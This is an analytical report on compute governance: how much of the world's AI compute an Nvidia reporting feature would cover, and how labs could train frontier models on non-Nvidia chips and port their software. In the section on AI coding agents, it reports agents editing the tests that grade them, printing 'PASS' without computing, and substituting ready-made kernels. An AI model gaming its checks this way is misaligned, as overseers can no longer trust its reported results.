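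Chip ownership also affects coverage, because the owner usually controls the software on the chips. Cloud companies own nearly all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. To put reporting software on the chips OpenAI uses, Nvidia would have to deal with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60 per cent of total Nvidia computing capacity. SpaceXAI and CoreWeave own roughly another tenth, and smaller owners, including dozens of neoclouds, own about a quarter.

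On these figures, Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement would probably cover less than a quarter of the company's capacity, or roughly a sixth of the world's, even if every foreign neocloud complied. Nvidia says that 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its name for national computing projects outside the United States. Many of these projects belong to foreign neoclouds. If foreign neoclouds have a similar share of Nvidia's chips, the requirement would cover about a tenth of the world's capacity.

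### Chips already in data centres

The percentages so far assume that every Nvidia chip has the feature, including those already in use. If the feature needed new hardware, coverage would start at zero and grow as Nvidia sold new chips. If the world's stock tripled in a year, new chips would make up two-thirds of it. If Nvidia sold 63 per cent of those new chips, the feature would cover 42 per cent of the total.

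More generally, if the stock multiplies by *g* each year and Nvidia's share of new sales is *s*, coverage after *t* years is

*s* × (1 − 1/*g*ᵗ).

With the same numbers, coverage reaches 56 per cent after two years and 61 per cent after three. It can never exceed *s*, however long the rule lasts. Growth has recently been slower than threefold. Epoch AI's latest figure is 2.6-fold in a year, which would give coverage of 39 per cent after one year and 54 per cent after two. If Nvidia's share of sales also fell to 50 per cent, the first-year figure would drop to 31 per cent.

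Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which would mean that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. If the delay stays the same and the stock triples each year, the feature would cover only 35 per cent of running chips a year after Nvidia began selling it. Retiring old chips would raise that share. Epoch AI doesn't model retirements, but they would make little difference in the first year or two because most of the stock is so new.

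For an individual lab, the amount of older capacity without the feature matters more than the percentage of capacity with it. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. If its capacity tripled and every addition were a new Nvidia chip with the feature, 67 per cent of its capacity would have the feature, but the 1.74 million H100e it started with would not. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for five months, those older chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations, eighteen times the training computation of GPT-6 Astra.

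How long this gap would last depends on the rule. If the aim is to monitor whichever runs are currently the largest, old chips quickly become less important. At the present growth of fivefold a year, the largest runs would outgrow a single site such as Colossus 1 in about eight months and OpenAI's entire 2025 fleet in a little under two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an older generation would take longer to drop out of frontier work, 2.7 to 3.9 years.

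An older cluster can still reach a fixed compute limit after the frontier has moved far beyond it. Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, in less than a week, and it will still be able to do so until its chips wear out or its owner replaces them. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years.

Firmware or software updates could add a weaker version of the feature much sooner, to the 13 million H100e of Nvidia chips that customers already had at the end of 2025. Five hyperscalers hold more than half of that capacity, so a few agreements could cover most of it. Those agreements would still leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are in some of the same companies' data centres.

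## Could a frontier model be trained with no Nvidia chips?

Google already trains its frontier models on TPUs. Anthropic also has access to enough non-Nvidia chips to match the largest training run with a published estimate, but OpenAI and SpaceXAI do not. About half of Anthropic's non-Nvidia chips are on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Far fewer large training runs are known to have used AMD's or Huawei's chips.

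### How much training one campus can do

Four numbers give a rough estimate of what a group of chips can do:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves in practice.

The Indiana campus, at New Carlisle, is the largest part of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to build data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, which agrees with the 20.8 petaflops that Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* gives for a server with 16 of them. If the whole campus worked on one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30 per cent utilisation, it would perform

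700,000 × 1.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The chips process 16-bit numbers about half as fast, so the total in that format would be about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. Training a model takes the same number of operations in either format, so it takes about twice as long in 16-bit.

The chip count is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates it partly from satellite images of the buildings. Its range of 500,000 to 1 million chips gives between 1.5 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations at 8-bit precision. Utilisation matters about as much, since the central estimate falls to 1.4 × 10²⁷ if utilisation is 20 per cent.

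Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus had grown to 818,000 H100e by October 2026, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations on the same assumptions. Epoch AI inferred from typical construction times that the two newest buildings had opened. It expects another 14 buildings, with the newer Trainium3 chips, to bring the campus to about 1.7 million H100e in early 2028.

The calculation assumes that all the chips can work together. Amazon groups them into units of 64, which share fast links called NeuronLink, and connects the units across buildings with a slower network. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* reports that Anthropic uses Rainier both to train Claude and to serve it to users. According to Lockwood, Amazon meant to run Rainier as a single system spread across the United States. None of these accounts gives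 the size of the largest job run on Rainier.

### How large frontier runs are now

GPT-6 Astra, at almost 10²⁷ operations, is the largest training run with a published compute figure. In mid-2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. At 30 per cent utilisation, the New Carlisle campus of late 2025 could have matched GPT-6 Astra's run in about six weeks with 8-bit numbers or twelve with 16-bit. By October 2026, the campus could have done so in about three and a half weeks with 8-bit numbers.

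The size of Anthropic's own largest run is less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total chip supply that its Mythos model took about 10²⁷ operations to train.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation Claude needs. Epoch AI, for example, had estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, though it marked the figure as speculative.

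The disclosure does not establish how much computation the strongest models need. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, and calls the figure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied on the forum that the word "most" leaves room for Mythos and its sibling Fable to have used more. He considered a case in which the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer using the new methods, which are roughly three times as efficient, would then still need about 10²⁶ operations to equal it.

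A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the largest known, takes about 220,000 H100e for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation. A run of 10²⁶, which has been enough for some frontier models, takes about 22,000. Both figures double if the developer trains in 16-bit. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, which about 2,200 H100e could perform in the same time. The smaller the run of concern, the more groups of non-Nvidia chips are large enough to perform it.

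### What developers have trained without Nvidia

**TPUs** have by far the strongest record among the alternatives to Nvidia chips. Google's report on PaLM, a 2022 language model, describes training on 6,144 TPUs at 46 per cent utilisation. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre, according to the model's 2025 technical report. When some chips failed, as often happens at that scale, the system paused for tens of seconds and then continued with the rest. Previously, it might have waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips were computing for 93.4 per cent of the run's duration, a figure that is not comparable with PaLM's utilisation rate. About 4.5 per cent of the training steps were repeats, run after engineers had gone back to fix problems with the model.

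Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists TPUs as the training hardware but gives no chip count. Other companies can use TPUs too. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained the server version of its language model on 8,192 of them, at about 52 per cent utilisation.

**Trainium** is harder to judge, because Anthropic uses three kinds of chip and reveals little about which trained which model. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 mentions only hardware from Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon trained its own Nova models on both Trainium and Nvidia chips. The evidence from Rainier shows that a frontier developer does some of its training on Trainium at a very large scale, but not that any leading model was trained on Trainium alone. There are no public figures for utilisation or failures on the Rainier campus.

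**AMD**'s published training runs are small. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how fast 3,072 AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer could train a model with a trillion parameters (weights). They reached 32 per cent of peak speed but did not train the model to completion. Zyphra, an American start-up, finished training a model called ZAYA1 on 1,024 of AMD's MI300X chips in 2025. ZAYA1 uses only 760 million of its 8.3 billion parameters for each word, so the run was thousands of times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's. Both projects suggest that AMD's hardware can train language models reasonably well, but a run with a hundred times as many chips would test the network and software much harder.

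**Huawei's Ascend** chips have been used to train larger models, mostly Huawei's own. According to its 2025 report, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using 8,192 Ascend chips at over 50 per cent utilisation. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, close to a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's total. Huawei trained another model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 chips and reported 30 per cent utilisation, up from an initial 19 per cent. That model routes each token through only a few of its many parts, so the chips have to exchange more data. Most frontier developers now use similar designs, so the 30 per cent figure is more relevant to them.

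Other developers have had more trouble with Ascend than Huawei has. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and met persistent technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the model. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend, but that is a smaller task than training a frontier language model. Other developers should probably expect worse results than Huawei's, because Huawei's engineers know the chips best.

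### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

DeepSeek's division of labour reflects the different hardware needs of each stage in a model's life cycle. Pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, needs the best network and the most reliable chips because all the chips have to stay synchronized.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many problems, software or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts. Each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips for this, and the copies don't have to exchange results while they work. A developer could therefore generate attempts on older or scattered chips, sending them new weights from time to time, and would need a tightly connected cluster only to adjust the weights.

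Serving users is even easier to spread out because the weights don't change. A chip that is bad at pretraining can still be good at serving.

Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which later training does not affect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's comparisons. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic did not run every capability test under the same conditions, so small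 gaps mean little, though the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is harder to dismiss.

A government monitoring training may therefore find that the linked cluster behind a model is much smaller than the total computation suggests. AMD or Ascend chips that could not handle a frontier pretraining run might still do much of the reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Features that recognise only large, synchronised clusters would have the same weakness.

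### Why one run cannot use a whole fleet

Google had 3.73 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025, which could in theory perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. But Google DeepMind had the use of perhaps 1.2 million H100e of them. If half of those were answering users' requests and a third of the rest were available for one final run, the run would have 200,000 H100e and could reach about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a nineteenth of the theoretical total, but still about as large as GPT-6 Astra's run.

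Most of the missing two-thirds of the research computing in this example would go to experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long, expensive pretraining run. These limits are partly a choice, because a lab in a hurry could cut experiments or serve fewer users and accept some loss of revenue and model quality.

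Distance and chip type are harder to overcome. A synchronised run tends to go only as fast as its slowest chips, so developers prefer to use one generation at a time. Google's fleet contains several. Epoch AI describes the v5p and v7 as built for training and the v5e and v6e as cheaper chips aimed more at inference, but the distinction is loose, because Google trained Gemini 2.0 on the v6e.

Google's chips are also spread over many places. In Epoch AI's data on large data centres, Google's biggest site in mid-2026 was at Pryor, Oklahoma, with about 310,000 H100e. Four sites in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had about 510,000 between them and are close enough together for fast links. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, though the model's report doesn't give the distances between them. Amazon's chips are much more concentrated. About half of the Trainium2 chips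 deployed by the end of 2025 were at New Carlisle.

### Who could train at the frontier if every Nvidia chip carried the features

| Fleet | Size in H100e | Largest known concentration | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | 3.7 million at the end of 2025; about 2 million more shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | About 310,000 at one site; about 510,000 around Omaha and Lincoln, if those sites hold mainly TPUs | Google, its cloud customers and, from 2026, some outside buyers |
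| Trainium | About 0.9 million at the end of 2025, counting only Trainium2 | 818,000 at New Carlisle in October 2026 | Amazon and its cloud customers, above all Anthropic |
| AMD Instinct | 0.46 million at Meta alone at the end of 2025 | Unclear; the published training runs used about 3,000 chips or fewer | Anyone who can buy or rent them, subject to export controls |
| Ascend | About 0.7 million in China at the end of 2025 | Perhaps 77,000 at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Mostly Chinese companies |

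**Google DeepMind** could continue training frontier models almost unaffected. It has the necessary chips and software, has already trained several generations of these models, and would lose only the Nvidia chips it uses for other work.

**Anthropic** could very probably train a frontier model without Nvidia chips too. The New Carlisle campus alone has several times the 220,000 H100e needed for a run of 10²⁷ operations, and Anthropic also rents TPUs. The remaining doubt is whether Trainium can handle an entire frontier pretraining run efficiently. But even at 10 per cent utilisation, the campus as it stood in October 2026 could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Anthropic would need Amazon's agreement, however, because it does not own the campus.

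**Meta** has enough AMD chips in theory. They are equivalent to 0.46 million H100s and could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, if Meta could connect them all and stop using them for other work. AMD has told investors that Meta used its chips to serve Llama, Meta's family of language models, but serving a model is much easier than training one. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need only a twentieth of the chips and seems feasible. A run of 10²⁷ would be a considerable risk because Meta has not published a large training run on AMD hardware.

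At the end of 2025, almost all of OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's chips were Nvidia's. To train a frontier model on chips without the governance features, they would have to buy or rent large numbers of non-Nvidia chips, which OpenAI has begun to do.

Chinese developers could train a model with 10²⁶ operations on Huawei's Ascend chips, but would struggle to reach 10²⁷. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July 2026, Horinger has about 77,000. The Ascend chips in use through 2025 do not support the 8-bit floating-point formats that American labs train with, so the chips' 16-bit rate is a fairer basis for estimating training time. At that rate and 30 per cent utilisation, Horinger could perform 1.8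 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and would need about 17 months to reach 10²⁷.

Combining sites would provide more computing power. All the Ascend chips in China together could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy more than half of them for that long. Only the Chinese government could plausibly arrange that. The number of Ascend chips is disputed, and estimates of production in 2025 range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

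**Everyone else** would depend mainly on Google and Amazon. A start-up or a foreign government could perform 10²⁶ operations by renting 22,000 H100e of TPUs or Trainium for three months. But it would need a contract with Google or Amazon, which would know who the customer was and how many chips it was using. A government could require the two companies to report such customers, even if the chips had no governance features. AMD's chips would be harder to monitor this way because they go to many owners, and a neocloud could build a cluster of 22,000 H100e.

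## How hard is it to move training off Nvidia's software?

A frontier lab could probably move its training off Nvidia's software within months, at a cost that is small compared with what it spends on computing. OpenAI and SpaceXAI would have to do this before they could train on chips without the governance features. A small company can now often run its model on another designer's chip after changing a few words of code, but making the model run fast may cost more than the company saves by using the cheaper chip.

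A training program depends on several layers of software. On Nvidia's chips, the lower layers are part of CUDA or built on it. AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, and Amazon's is Neuron. Google's TPUs rely on a compiler called XLA.

| Layer | AMD (ROCm) | TPU (XLA) | Trainium (Neuron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Carries over | Mostly carries over | Mostly carries over |
| Compiler | Same PyTorch compiler, retuned | XLA replaces it | Amazon's compiler replaces it |
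| Hand-written kernels | Some run after retuning, others need rewriting | Need rewriting | Need rewriting |
| Communication between chips | A modified copy of Nvidia's library | XLA and Google's own software | Amazon's own library |
| Debugging and recovery | New tools | New tools | New tools |

### What carries over and what doesn't

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source library, and others use Google's JAX. A PyTorch program lists operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and a backend carries them out on a particular kind of chip. AMD's backend accepts programs that specify a "cuda" device, the setting for Nvidia GPUs, so most of them need no changes to their PyTorch code. JAX programs already run on both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. In 2023, xAI described its training software as based on JAX. If that is still true, SpaceXAI would have less to rewrite for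 TPUs than a lab that uses PyTorch.

PyTorch used to work badly on TPUs. Google's first attempt to support it, in 2020, required developers to mark which parts of their code to compile and then wait a long time for the compiler. Some of Meta's research teams used this version, but it never spread, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023, according to *TPUv7*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025).

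Google and Meta released a replacement, TorchTPU, in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that developers can change "cuda" to "tpu" in their code and run it. The team checked this on the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Amazon released TorchNeuron, a similar backend for Trainium, in the same week. Both tools make it much easier to get a model running, but Simpson warns that the one-word change will not give a TPU's full speed.

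Much of the speed comes from the compiler, which combines operations so that the chip moves less data. On Nvidia and AMD GPUs, PyTorch's compiler usually produces code in Triton, a GPU programming language that OpenAI created. TPUs use XLA instead, which works best when it knows the size of every array in advance. TorchNeuron, the PyTorch backend for Amazon's Trainium chips, is stricter. Its compiled mode needs fixed sizes and recompiles the program for each new one, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a post on PyTorch's Korean forum. Developers therefore pad their inputs to standard lengths. This is more of a problem for reinforcement learning and serving, where answers vary in length, than for pretraining, which usually uses text cut to a fixed length anyway.

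Sometimes a lab should change the model itself to suit the new chip. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that many models split their attention calculations into blocks 64 numbers wide, while current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. A lab can choose wider blocks when it designs a new model, but changing them in a finished one would generally require more training.

Kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as attention, need the most rewriting. Labs write the most important ones by hand. CUDA kernels don't run on TPUs, where developers write kernels in a language called Pallas. Triton kernels can run on AMD's chips but usually need retuning to run fast.

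A method that works well on GPUs can work badly on TPUs. Some models route each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. The usual kernel for these models first sorts the tokens by expert, which is slow on TPUs. Google's engineers designed a kernel that avoids the sorting, and one of them reported that it was three to four times as fast. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, SemiAnalysis's Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) report that making the first large open model serve users efficiently through TorchTPU took hundreds of engineering hours. They expect other popular open models to become far easier to add once Google has optimised a handful.

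Developers who choose AMD may have to redo some of this work when the next chip arrives. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) note in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's MI455X uses a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, while Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to Blackwell.

Training across many chips also needs a library that moves results between them. Nvidia's is called NCCL, and AMD's RCCL is a modified copy. When Nvidia was about to redesign NCCL in 2025, it told SemiAnalysis that it would not help AMD adapt. On TPUs, XLA plans the data exchanges together with the arithmetic so the two can overlap. TorchTPU keeps PyTorch's usual commands for dividing a model among chips, so developers don't have to rewrite that part of their code. But as of November 2025, Google had not published the software it uses to train across several large groups of TPUs.

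There is less public evidence about debugging and recovery. In late 2025 Google's TPU compiler was still closed-source, and Patel and colleagues reported that even advanced users were frustrated because they couldn't find out what had gone wrong. TorchTPU has since added a slow mode that runs one operation at a time, which helps locate errors. Recovering from failures in a large run is harder to prepare for, because some failures appear only with thousands of chips. Google used its own system to resume its Gemini 2.5 run within seconds. A lab moving to AMD or Trainium would have to adapt its recovery software and then test it at full scale.

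### What the tests found

The most detailed public comparison of training on AMD and Nvidia chips is now two years old. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X against two Nvidia chips. On paper, the MI300X was about a third faster than the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. They timed matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the MI300X came out 14 per cent slower:

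| Chip | Advertised speed (trillion operations a second) | Measured speed | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 720 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |

Even this result needed a special software package that an AMD engineer had built for the test and that took five hours to compile.

They then trained four small models, or parts of models, on single servers. On Mistral 7B, the Nvidia chips were more than 2.5 times as fast as AMD's hardware running AMD's public software, which had no fast kernel for the model's slightly unusual form of attention. But with an unreleased version of the software, AMD's hardware beat both Nvidia chips on two Llama tests in 16-bit arithmetic, so it was evidently capable of more than the public software achieved.

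AMD was also weaker at networking. With two servers working together, Nvidia's H100s were 10 to 25 per cent faster than AMD's chips. On larger groups, AMD's communication library ran at half the speed of Nvidia's for the message sizes common in training. The AMD team working on that library had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips at the time.

AMD has improved a lot since then. In 2024, SemiAnalysis gave it no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By July 2026, it thought AMD had a great chance if it could fix two problems: slow production of its new server racks and a shortage of chips for its own software developers. However, most of the new evidence is about serving models rather than training them. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's optimisations often worked well alone but failed in combination. Until AMD fixed the fault in March 2026, one combination cut DeepSeek-R1's score on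 a test of school mathematics from above 95 per cent to close to zero. A milder fault, which lowered the score from 94 to about 80 per cent on one workload, was still there in July.

Faults like these would be more worrying in training. A user might notice a bad answer straight away, but a training run with slightly wrong arithmetic could go on for days before anyone saw that the model was learning poorly.

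MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, avoids part of this problem because it measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had submitted results using more than 11,000 H100s, and AMD had not submitted any results. AMD first entered in June 2025 by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, a far smaller job than frontier pretraining.

The best evidence that TPUs train well is the frontier models Google has trained on them, but Google used its own tools. The evidence for outsiders using PyTorch is newer. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports Google's figures for TorchTPU: tests on up to 8,000 TPUv7 chips, and utilisation of up to 52 per cent when training Qwen3-8B. That is well above Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb of 30 per cent for training on Nvidia GPUs. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model with a simple structure,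 and the 52 per cent may come from a test on far fewer than 8,000 chips.

Customers' accounts of moving to Trainium are scarce. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that the speech-recognition company Deepgram saw gains on some workloads after months of tuning Trainium2. Even a capable lab with the supplier's help can give up, as DeepSeek did after failing to train on Huawei's chips with Huawei's engineers on site.

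### How much AI systems help

AI coding agents can now do some of the porting. At an AMD event in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude to get the company's serving software running on AMD chips over a weekend. Serving software answers users rather than training models, and getting it to run is only the first step. But a year or two earlier, this would probably have taken a team much longer.

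Agents can also make kernels faster. AMD's agent GEAK writes and tunes them, and a companion program accepts a new kernel only if the whole system speeds up. According to Shan and colleagues, rewriting one type of matrix multiplication raised overall serving speed by 21.8 per cent on the MI355X. Another type, which models with many experts use heavily, did not improve beyond about 1.1 times its original speed.

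Checking the results was a large part of the work. AMD had to stop agents from editing the tests used to grade them, from printing "PASS" without doing the calculation, and from calling a ready-made AMD kernel instead of writing one. An early version of GEAK sometimes measured the old kernel by mistake and recorded the result as the agent's.

The chip designers are also using agents to attract customers. Google offers agent tools that move programs to TPUs and fix errors along the way, according to 杨's *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (2026). Amazon used agents to test TorchNeuron, according to Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026).

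Agents are well suited to writing kernels because they can check their results against the Nvidia version and test speed in minutes. They have no such reference or quick test for a fault that appears only after a week on 50,000 chips, and every attempt to reproduce it is expensive. Agents also need chips to test their code on, which has made AMD's internal shortage worse. AI has probably removed much of the labour of writing kernels, but there is no public example yet of agents moving a whole frontier training system from one designer's chips to another's.

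Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents to speed up CUDA, so AMD and Google may not catch up in speed. A lab that wants to leave Nvidia can still switch to slower chips if they are cheap enough.

### The cost of switching

Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a TPUv7 costs Google 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, mainly because Google pays Broadcom a smaller profit margin than Nvidia charges on its systems. Google's customers also have to pay Google's margin. Patel and colleagues put the price for a very large customer such as Anthropic at about $1.60 per chip-hour, up to 30 per cent below the cost of a GB200.

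The TPUv7's peak speed is about 10 per cent lower, so the saving on the same amount of peak computation is smaller:

1 − 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 22 per cent.

This means a fairly poor port can still break even. If the GB200 runs at 30 per cent utilisation, the TPU needs about 23 per cent to do the same work for the same money. Against the more expensive GB300, Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would break even at 19 per cent, and they thought it could reach 40.

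To see how long the move takes to pay for itself, let *B* be the yearly bill on Nvidia chips for the work that moves, *s* the fraction saved, *P* the one-off engineering cost, and *m* the number of months in which the buyer pays for the new chips but gets no useful work from them. The payback time in years is

*P* / (*s* × *B*) + (*m* / 12) × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. Suppose a lab with OpenAI's bill moves a quarter of its work, worth $4.1 billion a year, to new chips. It assigns 300 engineers for a year at $1 million each, a deliberately generous guess. The two smaller buyers in the table pay $500,000 per engineer. All three buyers save 22 per cent and lose three months of work on the new chips.

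| Buyer | Yearly bill for the work that moves | Engineers | Engineering cost | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $4.1 billion | 300 | $300 million | $0.9 billion | 15 months |
| Mid-sized developer | $20 million | 10 | $5 million | $4.4 million | 2 years |
| Start-up | $2 million | 3 | $1.5 million | $0.44 million | 4.3 years |

Salaries account for only about four months of the frontier lab's 15-month payback time, and idle chips account for the rest. Doubling the engineering cost would lengthen the payback time to 19 months, while cutting the lost time from three months to one would shorten it to under eight. AI agents would therefore help a large lab more by speeding up the work than by replacing engineers. The start-up would benefit more from replacing engineers, since most of its cost is salaries.

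The result depends heavily on utilisation. If the lab reached 40 per cent on TPUs, against 30 per cent on Nvidia's chips, its saving would rise to 42 per cent and it would recover its costs in about half a year. At 23 per cent on TPUs, it would save nothing and so never recover them.

A lab might accept the cost of leaving Nvidia's software to avoid a governance feature. In the same example, the engineers and the idle chips together cost $1.1 billion, about 7 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 computing bill. OpenAI could afford that, and might pay it if it thought the feature threatened its ability to train.

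Time may be a bigger deterrent than money. Frontier training runs are growing fivefold a year, so a lab that fell three months behind would face rivals whose runs were about 50 per cent larger. It can avoid most of this delay by continuing to train on Nvidia chips while a separate team gets other chips ready. A lab with advance notice of a new rule would therefore find it much easier to leave Nvidia than one that had to switch at once.

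### Why small buyers stay and large labs can leave

A frontier lab runs a few models on an enormous number of chips, so it can spend a month improving one kernel and recover the cost across the whole fleet. It already employs engineers who write many of its kernels for Nvidia's chips, and chip designers will send their own engineers to help such a large customer. Patel and colleagues argue that Google's weaker public tools matter little to Anthropic, which has former Google compiler experts and trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of chip, including TPUs.

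A smaller company depends on software that other people wrote, which may include dozens of open-source libraries. Developers usually make these libraries work on Nvidia chips first, and sometimes only on Nvidia chips. If one fails on an AMD chip, the company has to fix it or wait. The company also gets worse prices and may struggle to find other chips to rent, because Nvidia has invested in several neoclouds, which gives them a reason not to offer its competitors' products. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron should reduce this dependence over time, but both were released publicly only weeks ago.

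The buyers most dependent on CUDA are therefore the least likely to carry out a frontier training run. Their dependence would help a governance scheme that aimed to cover as many chip owners as possible, but it would help much less if the aim were to limit the largest labs.

Even a large lab would find some of its work hard to move. Researchers constantly try new model designs, and each may need new kernels before it runs fast, as Mistral's form of attention did on the MI300X. In 2024, AMD's chips also needed a tuning step to reach good speed, which took an hour or two and had to be repeated after even minor code changes. A final training run is easier in this respect, because the design is fixed and the lab has to optimise it only once. A lab could keep most experiments on Nvidia chips and move only the final run, although it would want to repeat some tests on the new chips first.

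## What do the labs' deals with several chip suppliers show?

Anthropic has already taken on most of the work and expense of being able to do without Nvidia. It trains on TPUs and Trainium chips and owes their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not it uses the chips. OpenAI has signed deals for about 18 gigawatts of non-Nvidia chips, but few of them are running, and its largest training runs still seem to be on Nvidia hardware. Meta is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

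### What the labs have signed

Companies usually give the size of these deals in gigawatts of power. H100s drawing about a third of a gigawatt could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in 90 days, and newer chips would need less power.

| Date | Parties | Chips | Announced size | Term | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024, expanded Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to Apr 2036 | About 1.1 GW in Indiana in Oct 2026 |
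| 2025 | Meta, Google | Google Cloud capacity | $10bn | Six years | Probably little at the end of 2025 |
| Sept 2025, replaced Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Nvidia | Vera Rubin | 10 GW at first; later 5 GW | Not published | Most of OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was older Nvidia chips |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, AMD | MI450 series and successors | 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 | First racks |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, Broadcom | OpenAI's own chip | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | Broadcom is shipping; amount not published |
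| Oct 2025, expanded 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Broadcom | TPU | Over 1 GW, then about 3.5 GW more; at least $121.3bn to Google | Google minimum runs Apr 2026 to July 2033 | Not published |
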